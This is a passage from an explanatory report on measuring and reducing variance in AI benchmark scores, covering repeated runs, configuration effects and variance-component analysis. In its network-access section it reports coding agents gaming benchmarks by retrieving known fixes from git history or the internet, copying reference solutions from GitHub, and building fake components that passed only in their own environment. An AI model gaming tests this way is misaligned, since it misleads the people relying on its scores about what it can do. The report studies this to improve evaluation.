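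Repeating runs is likely to help more here than it did on the LeetCode problems. In the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. It would therefore solve 37% of tasks in some attempts but not others, compared with about 20% of the LeetCode problems.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each configuration 30 times. It tested 12 models and, separately, ten reasoning strategies with one model, on six tasks that ranged from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. A strategy might ask for one answer or search through many partial solutions. On a question-answering task, the top strategy outscored its nearest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the top model did so in 88%. A team that ran each of the top two strategies once would have a roughly one in four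 chance of not seeing the better one win.

Lowering the temperature to 0 didn't reliably reduce the spread in scores, and neither did better prompts, better answer parsing or more reasoning effort. Better prompts and parsing did raise the average scores. In search strategies, the model has to judge its own partial solutions. Replacing these judgements with exact ones on an arithmetic game reduced the spread and raised the scores.

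Potatmitis and colleagues attribute only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance in item results to "pure repeat effects", which are shifts that affect a whole run. Random changes in single answers mostly end up in the unexplained remainder, which is about a quarter of the variance. Answers can therefore differ between reruns even though the percentage is small. The variance formula assumes that these changes don't push all the items in a run the same way, and the small percentage means that this is mostly true.

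### When runs are not independent

The formula holds only if results are independent across items and runs, once each item's difficulty is accounted for. Suppose an outage makes 50 of the 500 items fail in one run. If the model would normally get 70% of them right, that run's score drops by 7 points. Five runs might then score 70, 71, 69, 70 and 63, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points instead of the 1.0 the formula gives.

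As a check, the team can calculate the run-to-run standard deviation both directly from the run scores and from the item results, as √(μ_w/N). If the direct figure is much larger, something probably affected many items in the same run. Statisticians call variation beyond what a model predicts *overdispersion*. The 23 LiveMCPBench runs have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, which exceeds even the 4.7 points that independent results could give if all 95 tasks were equally hard, though chance could explain a gap that small.

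In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found overdispersion on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The results varied more than predicted by a model in which an agent's chance of success depends only on its ability and the task's difficulty. A version that allows for extra variation fitted markedly better. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The extra variation could arise without reruns influencing each other, for example if an agent is unusually good at some tasks for its overall ability.

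The check can miss other problems. If a provider returns a stored answer every time, μ_w will be close to zero and the model will look perfectly consistent. If the provider changes the model between runs, the scores may drift. Zhou and colleagues say they couldn't test for drift because they sent all five runs in one batch job and didn't know the order in which the provider processed them. They recommend recording the time of each request or deliberately mixing the runs. A team testing several models can also alternate between them, so that a slow network or an overloaded tool affects all of them about equally.

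The run scores may also not be normally distributed. Atil and colleagues reported clearly non-normal scores in 20 runs of two models. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, 11 of 12 configurations passed a test for normality, but with only ten scores each, the test would detect only large departures. With so few runs, a report can easily list every score alongside the standard deviation.

### Choosing the number of runs

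Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs. For each item, the team calculates R/(R−1) × p̂(1−p̂), where R is the number of runs and p̂ is the share of them that were correct. An item answered correctly in one of two runs gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and an item with the same result both times gives 0. The average over all items estimates μ_w, the mean within-item variance. To estimate σ_b², the variance between items, the team subtracts μ_w/R from the variance of the p̂ values.

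Estimating the standard deviation from item-level results is much better than relying on the run scores alone. With three run scores, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. The item-based estimate uses hundreds of items, but it assumes the items are independent, so it is still worth checking against the standard deviation of the run scores once there are more runs.

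For a claim about these exact items, the number of runs needed for a standard error s is

R = μ_w / (N × s²).

In the example with 500 items, reducing the standard error to 0.5 points takes four runs, and reducing it to 0.25 points takes 16. Small benchmarks need many more. With 30 items and μ_w = 0.15, a single run has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 13 runs. *When LLMs get significantly worse* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ran the 30 problems of AIME 2025 ten times and the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro only once, which made sense given the benchmarks' sizes.

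For a claim about similar items, the team first looks at μ_w/σ_b², the ratio of within-item to between-item variance. In the example, even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 13%, so beyond a few runs the money is better spent on new items. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of runs is √(μ_w c_p / (σ_b² c_g)), where c_p is the cost of a new item and c_g is the cost of one answer. In the example, this comes to between five and six runs if an item costs 100 times as much as an answer, and about two if it costs ten times as much.

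A pilot gives only a rough estimate. When Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict 1 + μ_w/σ_b² for the other half, their predictions were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average, which is large when the median value is 1.34. The team should recalculate as more runs come in.

Comparing two agents takes more runs than measuring one, because both scores vary. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 runs per agent. These run counts apply to a difference on the same 500 tasks.

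Blackwell and colleagues suggest adding runs until a *prediction interval* is narrow enough. It estimates where future scores will fall, so it is wider than a confidence interval for the average. After n runs with standard deviation s, the interval for the average of n' new runs is the observed average plus or minus

t × s × √(1/n + 1/n'),

where t is the multiplier from Student's t distribution. With five runs and a standard deviation of 1.0 point, one new run should fall within 3.0 points of the average, and the average of five new runs within 1.8. This is the right interval for telling another team what to expect if it reruns the same configuration.

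At temperature 0 with a fixed seed, Blackwell and colleagues rarely needed more than three runs to get an interval no wider than 1 point. But their questions had answers of a word or two, which left little room for the text to differ between runs. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow is risky, because two or three scores can be nearly identical by chance. A team can guard against this by setting a minimum number of runs in advance.

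## Which parts of the evaluation setup move scores, and by how much

Rerunning an unchanged configuration shows how much a score varies by chance. To measure the configuration's effect, a team has to change part of it and check whether the score moves by more than that. Liparulo and Pierri (2026) measured both in *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling*. Their agents build models of electronic components by calling a design tool's functions, and the score is the share of required calls an agent carries out correctly. Liparulo and Pierri tested 16 configurations of each language model, combining four system prompts (standing instructions), two styles of tool description and two ways of handling earlier tasks. For two of the language models, they then ran the best and worst configurations ten times each on 60 tasks.

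Gemma 4 26B averaged 0.973 in its best configuration and 0.829 in its worst, with run-to-run standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.038. The standard error of this 14.4-point gap is only about 1.2 points, so chance can't explain it. But the gap is the full range across 16 configurations, so it is much larger than the standard deviation across them, which would probably be about 4 points if the 16 average scores roughly followed a bell curve.

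Run-to-run variance also depends on the configuration. Llama 3.1 8B had a standard deviation of 0.033 in its best configuration and 0.109 in its worst, where nine of the ten runs scored close to zero and the tenth did much better. A team that has measured the variance in one configuration can't assume it is the same in another.

### Model endpoint and version

Companies that serve the same open-weight model may store its weights at different precisions, so the model's name doesn't fully identify what a team is testing. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run. *Forty Questions* (2026) audited 104 *endpoints* (individual services that offer a model) on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to such companies. Their declared precision ranged from 16-bit to 4-bit, and some had no declared precision.

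*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Scores on AIME 2025 ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, although the paper's introduction gives the gap as 12.5 points. The six endpoints with 8-bit precision or a "Turbo" label averaged 9.0 points lower on AIME than the 13 with 16-bit precision, and 5.5 points lower on MATH-500. The MATH-500 result is stronger evidence because nine points on AIME is fewer than three problems. Quick tests with MMLU-style knowledge questions didn't show the difference, so long mathematics or coding problems are better for checking an endpoint.

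Some providers also have bugs. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each, and found differences between providers for every model. Some providers returned empty answers or cut answers off before the advertised length limit. Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120B performed the same at all three effort levels. Providers served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is a problem because people most want scores for new models.

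In this test, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. In its normal evaluations, it usually makes sure no errors remain before reporting a score. The same provider could get quite different scores under these two rules, so the rule for failed requests belongs in the description of the configuration. The programming interface belongs there too, because MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through its own interface than through the standard OpenAI-style one.

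### Prompt and answer format

Trivial changes to a prompt could greatly change the scores of older models. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues found that changes to spacing, separators and similar formatting could move the accuracy of one model, Llama 2 13B, by up to 76 points. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that this work tested open models with worked examples in the prompt. Recent tests of strong models on ordinary questions show nothing close to a 76-point change, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

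The choice of prompt could still change the rankings of models from early 2025. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models on many versions of each prompt with the same meaning. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so someone could support a particular ranking by choosing the prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that the best of several prompting methods raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. The reasoning model o3 Mini gained less than the models that don't reason before answering.

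Reasoning models seem to be much less sensitive to the prompt, at least on multiple-choice questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three prompts: a plain request for the answer, detailed instructions for reasoning, and a demand for a single letter and nothing else. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the three. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores this high leave little room for a prompt to help, but QwQ-32B was just as steady at about 93%. This is probably because these models work through the question before they answer, even when told to give only a letter.

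Ku's data also include an apparent prompt effect that did not appear on a larger test. On a separate test of 77 questions, a small model based on Llama 8B scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

Epoch AI found that four public code libraries each implement GPQA-Diamond differently. Some ask for step-by-step reasoning, some require a fixed last line such as "Answer: C", and some add a system message. Their default temperatures are 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so these differences were not statistically significant, and rerunning a single implementation produced about as much variation.

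The 6-point range therefore includes run-to-run noise as well as any effect of prompts and temperatures. Suppose six prompts are equally good and a single run has a standard deviation of 2 points. If a team runs each prompt once, the highest and lowest scores will be about 5 points apart on average. Epoch AI's result is compatible with no effect, but also with a real effect of a few points.

The answer format also matters when the grader is strict, as in the earlier example of "2 hours 15 minutes". *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) graded answers from 29 open-weight models both strictly and by content. Human raters confirmed 98.1% of the answers that only content grading accepted. The study also used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates in every condition so that the results would not depend on one wording.

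A prompt change that does little harm to most models can still sharply lower the agent scores of others. When Liparulo and Pierri added worked examples to their basic system prompt, Gemma 4 31B's average score fell from 0.913 to 0.571 and the smaller Gemma 4 E4B's fell from 0.694 to 0.179. Both Gemma models made few wrong calls but often stopped calling tools. The same examples changed the other five models' scores by less than 6 points.

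### Decoding settings and reasoning budget

Temperature often has little effect on the average score. Across Liparulo and Pierri's 16 configurations, Gemma 4 26B averaged 0.896 at temperature 0, 0.889 at 0.5 and 0.881 at 1. But changing the temperature to 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points, as described in the previous section.

The amount of reasoning usually affects scores more. When Ku switched off the reasoning phase in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two of the eight models that allowed it, accuracy fell by up to 8 points, mostly on logic questions.

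An evaluator may also limit the total number of tokens a model can use on a task. If the limit is too low, the model fails tasks that it could have solved with more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with much higher limits than usual. The table shows the average gain over the highest limit in the usual range.

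| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding tasks) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
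| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and on both of the top two benchmarks the gain varied a lot between models. The pattern is still plausible, because the two coding benchmarks already had large budgets, while the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam stops a model long before further work stops being useful. A low limit can also hide progress, because newer models generally scored higher with large budgets.

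Letting models submit more than one answer also raised scores, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Such a score is closer to "right at least once in several attempts" than to ordinary accuracy, so it isn't comparable with a score from single answers.

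### Harness and tools

A harness determines what an agent can see and do. It may offer a single command line or separate tools for searching and editing files, and it may keep the full history of the work or discard older parts. Some harnesses also stop commands that run too long.

Changing the harness can have a large effect or almost none. Zhang and colleagues cite a fall from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it moved from a coding scaffold to a general-purpose one, the same 34-point drop as in the earlier GPT-5 example. On the full SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gaps for three open-weight models run on 642 repaired coding tasks in three scaffolds that all suit coding. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3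 and 7.5 for Inkling.

Each score comes from a single run, with a standard error of 0.6 to 1.4 points. GLM-5.3's gap could easily be due to chance. Kimi K3's gap is the only statistically significant difference among the two models' six scaffold comparisons. Both models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for one scaffold to outscore another. The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

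Dan and colleagues also report that the scaffold explains 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. These percentages describe single attempts, where most of the variation comes from the task and from chance. Averaging over 642 tasks removes much of that variation from the score. About 94% of attempts succeed, so 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between the scaffolds' average scores, which is enough to change the order of close competitors.

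Across many benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that the best and worst models differ by 45 points and the best and worst harnesses by 9. These figures depend on which models and harnesses are compared. The calculation also assumes that each harness has the same effect on every model, so it misses cases where a harness helps one model and hurts another. Hardy and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. Consistency was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and 0.151 for the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

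Small changes to a harness can also move scores. When Liparulo and Pierri shortened each tool's description to one sentence, the share of failed calls rose for all seven models and roughly doubled for most, but Gemma 4 31B's overall score rose from 0.819 to 0.868. On tasks that didn't depend on each other, keeping the history of earlier tasks cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.667 to 0.192 but changed the other models' scores by at most 3 points.

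Small tests of scaffolds are easy to misread because scores also vary between identical runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changing one scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score on 15 τ-bench tasks from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks. But in the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score went from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks, when it was rerun with nothing changed. The paper therefore presents the scaffold differences as rough estimates and doesn't test their significance.

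Part of a harness's apparent advantage may be speed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's Codex with Terminus-2, a basic scaffold, on Terminal-Bench 2.1. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. With limits 32 times longer, most of that gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage at the standard limits therefore came mostly from helping these models finish in time, rather than from making them better at solving problems.

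### Computing resources and time limits

Agents run programs, so they need memory, processors and time. Anthropic studied this in February 2026, after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that up to 6% of the tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

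The cause was how Anthropic enforced the benchmark's recommended resources. Each task runs in a *container*, an isolated environment with a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit at which the system kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the figure temporarily.

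Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the specification and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the uncapped one, but not in proportion to the drop in errors.

Increasing memory to as much as three times the specification changed the success rate by less than 2 points, which is within the noise. The extra memory prevented crashes that had nothing to do with the quality of the agent's solution. The score barely changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

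Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while success rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes could explain at most 1.6 points of that increase, even if every rescued attempt had succeeded. The rest came from agents using approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task, an agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which works with generous memory but crashes the container under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need far less memory. Both limits are reasonable, but a tight one favors economical solutions, while a generous one also gives credit for heavy ones.

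The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts at each, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, but it didn't rigorously test other companies' models.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount and the hard limit of computing resources, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the specification meets this condition. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are known to match. Its staff noticed that scores seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the model's API was slower at busy times, but they didn't measure the effect.

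*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) supports the main result, finding that removing the memory and time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly ran out of time. Running many tasks at once made the timeouts worse because the tasks shared a network connection, which slowed downloads. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests of Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code.

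McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but their comparison started from 7.3 million tokens, which they equate with a limit of 3.3 hours. Most of the benefit of extra time could easily come before that point, so their result does not necessarily conflict with these findings.

How a harness grades unfinished work can matter as much as the time limit. Dan and colleagues gave agents 50 minutes per task and graded whatever code existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the deadline in 78 of its 642 attempts, and 65 of those still passed. If the harness had counted every timeout as a failure, the model's score would have been about 85% instead of 94.9%.

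### Network access

Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent with internet access can look up the fix. The agent may also find it in the project's *git history*, the record of all changes to the code, if the benchmark's builders left later changes in it.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for Cursor, which makes a coding agent, Jain measured how scores changed under a stricter setup. This setup removed the git history and blocked all internet access except to sites for installing software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than 1 point.

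The effect was large enough to reverse the order of two models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% in the standard setup but trailed it by 71.6% to 76.1% in the strict one. Open access also inflated the apparent benefit of reasoning. Raising Opus 4.8's effort from low to maximum added 11.7 points with open access and 7.7 without it.

Jain used an AI agent to inspect the attempts and concluded that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. The score fell by much less than that, so the model could evidently solve many of these tasks without retrieving the fix. Jain warns that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, because models cheated more when told to work without stopping.

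These are a vendor's own tests, but Dan and colleagues saw something similar while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. One leading model solved 351 tasks by copying reference solutions from GitHub, and it still solved only 237 of them after they blocked the site. The 114 tasks it no longer solved are about 16% of the benchmark.

Blocking the network can also produce false passes. Some agents that couldn't download a software component built a fake one, and their code passed when the harness graded it in the agent's own environment but failed in a clean copy. So Dan and colleagues now grade all their main results in a clean copy.

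### Excluded and repaired items

Teams often leave out items that don't run reliably on their machines, perhaps because a test needs network access or an old software package no longer installs. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's description of its evaluation method, Epoch uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

If a team drops k of N items, the score can change by at most k/N. The change reaches that limit when a model solves all the remaining items and none of the dropped ones, or the reverse. The limit is 3.2 points for the 16 tasks Epoch AI dropped and 4.6 points for the 23 OpenAI dropped. The actual effect is usually much smaller. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard would change only from 59.9% to 59.8%. A team should still choose its exclusions before seeing the results,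 because otherwise it could remove the items its preferred model failed.

Repairs to a benchmark can have larger effects on scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, though 223 of the repairs changed only the grading files.

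Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one, the grader required a database file to stay identical down to the last byte, a requirement missing from the instructions. Other tasks broke after release because websites or software they relied on changed. The repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, changed the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points and moved some by up to three places in the ranking. The overall order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). Since most of the faulty tasks were hard, the repairs mainly helped strong agents, and the two weakest scored slightly lower than before. No fixed correction can therefore convert a 2.0 score into a 2.1 score.

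## Separating run-to-run variance from configuration variance

Many of the tests in the previous section changed one part of the setup and ran each version once, so their results mix the effect of the setup with chance. Separating the two takes repeated runs of several configurations, ideally in a *crossed design*, which combines every level of one factor with every level of the others.

### Setting up the experiment

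1. Write down the factors that could vary under the claim. For a claim about "prompts and harnesses a competent team might use", these are the prompt and the harness. The model version, token budget and grader stay fixed.
2. Choose the levels of each factor before seeing any scores, preferably by drawing them at random from a longer list of acceptable ones. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends six to ten prompt wordings, since they are cheap to write, and wants two experts to confirm that they are equivalent.
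3. Combine every level of each factor with every level of the others. Three prompts and two harnesses make six combinations, or *cells*.
4. Run each cell at least twice, with new answers and new grades each time. Six cells with two runs each make 12 runs.
5. Use the same items in every cell, and mix the order of the runs so that a slow server doesn't affect only one harness.

Each added factor multiplies the number of runs, so a third factor with two levels would double the 12 runs to 24. Adding judges doesn't require new model runs, because each judge can grade the same saved answers. A team with a small budget can use a random subset of the items, as long as every cell gets the same subset. The run-to-run variance will be larger than on the full benchmark, because fewer items go into each score.

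Teams most often skip the fourth step. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) added typos, extra spaces, rewordings and similar changes to the questions in eight benchmarks, and found that these could account for up to half of the variance in a model's results. But it ran each version only once, so an answer that was right in one version and wrong in another may have changed by chance. The paper therefore describes its estimate as an upper bound.

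The same problem affects interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems for agents, attributes 52.3% of the variance in its results to the tasks and 15.9% to the configurations. The paper interprets the remaining 31.8% as a sign that different agents are good at different tasks. That may be true, but the remainder also includes any noise left in the averages, so 31.8% overstates the share due to specialisation.

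Small experiments can easily produce an interaction by chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tripled, from one task to three out of 15, when the scaffold included worked examples. As the previous section described, one of Sonnet's scores also changed by two tasks between runs of the same setup.

Cached responses can invalidate repeated runs of a judge as well as those of a model. When Anand first asked judges to grade the same answers again, 99.8% of the repeats were copies of an earlier response. The copies were detected from the identifier attached to each response.

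### A worked example with 20 runs

Suppose a team draws four configurations at random from a list of reasonable ones and runs each five times on the same items.

| Configuration | Scores of the five runs | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72 | 70 | 2.5 |
| B | 72, 73, 74, 75, 76 | 74 | 2.5 |
| C | 64, 65, 66, 67, 68 | 66 | 2.5 |
| D | 76, 77, 78, 79, 80 | 78 | 2.5 |

The run-to-run variance is the average of the last column, 2.5, which gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

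The team estimates the configuration variance from the four means, which average 72. Their differences from 72 are −2, 2, −6 and 6, and the squares of these add up to 80. Dividing by 3 gives a variance of 26.7. This is slightly too large, because each mean comes from only five runs and would change a little if the team repeated them. That change has a variance of 2.5/5 = 0.5. Subtracting it leaves 26.2, so the configurations have a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Each of the estimates, 2.5 and 26.2, is a *variance component*, the part of the total variance that one source contributes.

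As a formula, with R runs per configuration:

configuration variance = variance of the configuration means − (run-to-run variance / R)

The correction is tiny here, but it can be larger than the variance of the means itself. If the run-to-run standard deviation were 8 points and the team had run each configuration only twice, noise alone would contribute 64/2 = 32 to the variance of the means. With the same four means, the estimate of configuration variance would be 26.7 − 32 = −5.3. Teams usually report a negative estimate as zero. Such an estimate means the experiment was too noisy to detect a difference between the configurations, and it doesn't show that they perform equally well.

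How precisely the team knows the average of 72 depends on the claim.

| What the claim covers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The average of these four configurations | √(2.5/20) = 0.35 | 72 ± 0.7 |
| The average of all configurations like these | √(26.7/4) = 2.6 | 72 ± 8.2 |

The second interval is so wide partly because four configurations give only three degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.18.

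A team that ignored the grouping would calculate the standard deviation of all 20 scores, which is 4.8, and divide it by √20 to get a standard error of 1.1. That is three times too large for a claim about the four configurations the team tested, and less than half the correct value for a claim about similar configurations.

Both intervals apply only to these exact items. If the choice of items adds a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier table of claims, the standard error for similar items and configurations is √(6.7 + 4) = 3.3 points. Adding configurations wouldn't reduce the item variance of 4, because every run uses the same items.

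### What changing one factor at a time misses

Now suppose that the same four configurations came from crossing two prompts with two harnesses.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 70 (A) | 74 (B) |
| Prompt 2 | 66 (C) | 78 (D) |

Prompt 2 loses 4 points in the first harness and gains 4 in the second, so its average effect is zero even though it changes the score in both. A team that started with A and changed one factor at a time would gain 4 points from the second harness and lose 4 from the second prompt. It would conclude that prompt 2 is worse and expect about 70 from making both changes, but that combination scores 78, the highest of the four.

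The crossed design lets us divide the variation among the four means by source. Their squared distances from the overall mean add up to 80, of which 64 comes from the difference between the harnesses, 0 from the prompts and 16 from the interaction. Noise would contribute only about 0.5 to each of these, so the interaction is real.

A drawback of the grid is that its four cells contain only two harnesses, which average 68 and 76. For a claim about harnesses in general with these two prompts, the standard error is 4 points rather than 2.6. With only one degree of freedom, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7, so the team has learned almost nothing about harnesses it didn't try.

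Engineers have known about this problem for a long time. In *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, the statistician describes a factory that tested two changes to a ball bearing, one to its shape and one to its heat treatment. The bearings lasted 18 units of time with neither change, 23 with the first, 21 with the second and 106 with both. Box says manufacturers had probably missed this combined effect for decades because most engineers varied one factor at a time.

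*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested agents using every combination of five open-weight models and five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 attempts. All attempts used the same server software, context window and one-hour time limit. On tasks that required the agent to use hospital websites, Qwen3.6 scored 0.42 in Codex and 0.47 in Claude Code, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.00 in Codex and 0.26 in Claude Code. Someone who compared these two harnesses using only Qwen3.6 would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

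On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. These percentages aren't variance components, because Wang and colleagues report the raw shares without subtracting the noise in each cell's average. The run-to-run share has 50 degrees of freedom (two for each of the 25 cells) and the interaction has 16. Run-to-run variation would therefore add about 16/50 of the 18%, or 6 percentage points, to the interaction, which is half of the interaction's reported share.

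The correction is larger where success is rare. On workflow tasks such as screening patients for clinical trials, run-to-run variation accounted for 40% of the variance and the model for 36%. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for the other 24%, but chance would produce about 16 of those points. The evidence that the harness matters is much stronger for finding facts in long patient histories, where the harness alone accounted for 25% of the variance and the interaction for another 15%.

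### Gauge studies and generalizability theory

Factories have used the same calculation for decades to check measuring instruments, in a *gauge repeatability and reproducibility study*. In a typical study, two operators each measure the same ten parts twice. The differences between an operator's two measurements of the same part give the repeatability. The differences between operators give the reproducibility, including cases where the operators disagree more about some parts than others. For a benchmark, the model is the part, the configuration is the operator and each run is a repeated measurement. Engineers subtract the repeatability before they report the reproducibility, so the reproducibility corresponds to configuration variance.

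The first step is to calculate repeatability separately for each group of repeats. NIST's *Analysis of repeatability*, part of an engineering handbook, then recommends plotting the results to see whether repeatability depends on the operator or the gauge. The groups should be combined only if they are about equally precise. The four configurations in the worked example all have a variance of 2.5, so averaging is safe. Averaging would be misleading for Llama 3.1 8B in Liparulo and Pierri's tests, where the run-to-run standard deviation was more than three times as large in the worst configuration as in the best.

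*Generalizability theory* extends this to any number of factors. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on educational testing, where a pupil's mark depends on the questions, the examiner and the day as well as the pupil. The researcher first names the *object of measurement*, whatever the researcher wants to distinguish using the scores. Anything else that could have been different, such as the prompt or the judge, is a *facet*.

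The work then has two stages. A *generalizability study* estimates the variance components from a crossed experiment, as in the worked example. A *decision study* uses them to predict the error of designs that nobody has run yet. With C configurations and R runs of each, the standard error for a claim about similar configurations is

√(configuration variance / C + run-to-run variance / (C × R)).

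The table applies this to the components from the worked example, 26.2 and 2.5.

| Configurations | Runs of each | Total runs | Predicted standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 2.6 |

Spreading the original 20 runs over 20 configurations would more than halve the error, whereas doing ten times as many runs of the same four configurations would barely reduce it. But with only one run per configuration, the team could not estimate the run-to-run variance. Ten configurations with two runs each is a good compromise if the team also needs that estimate.

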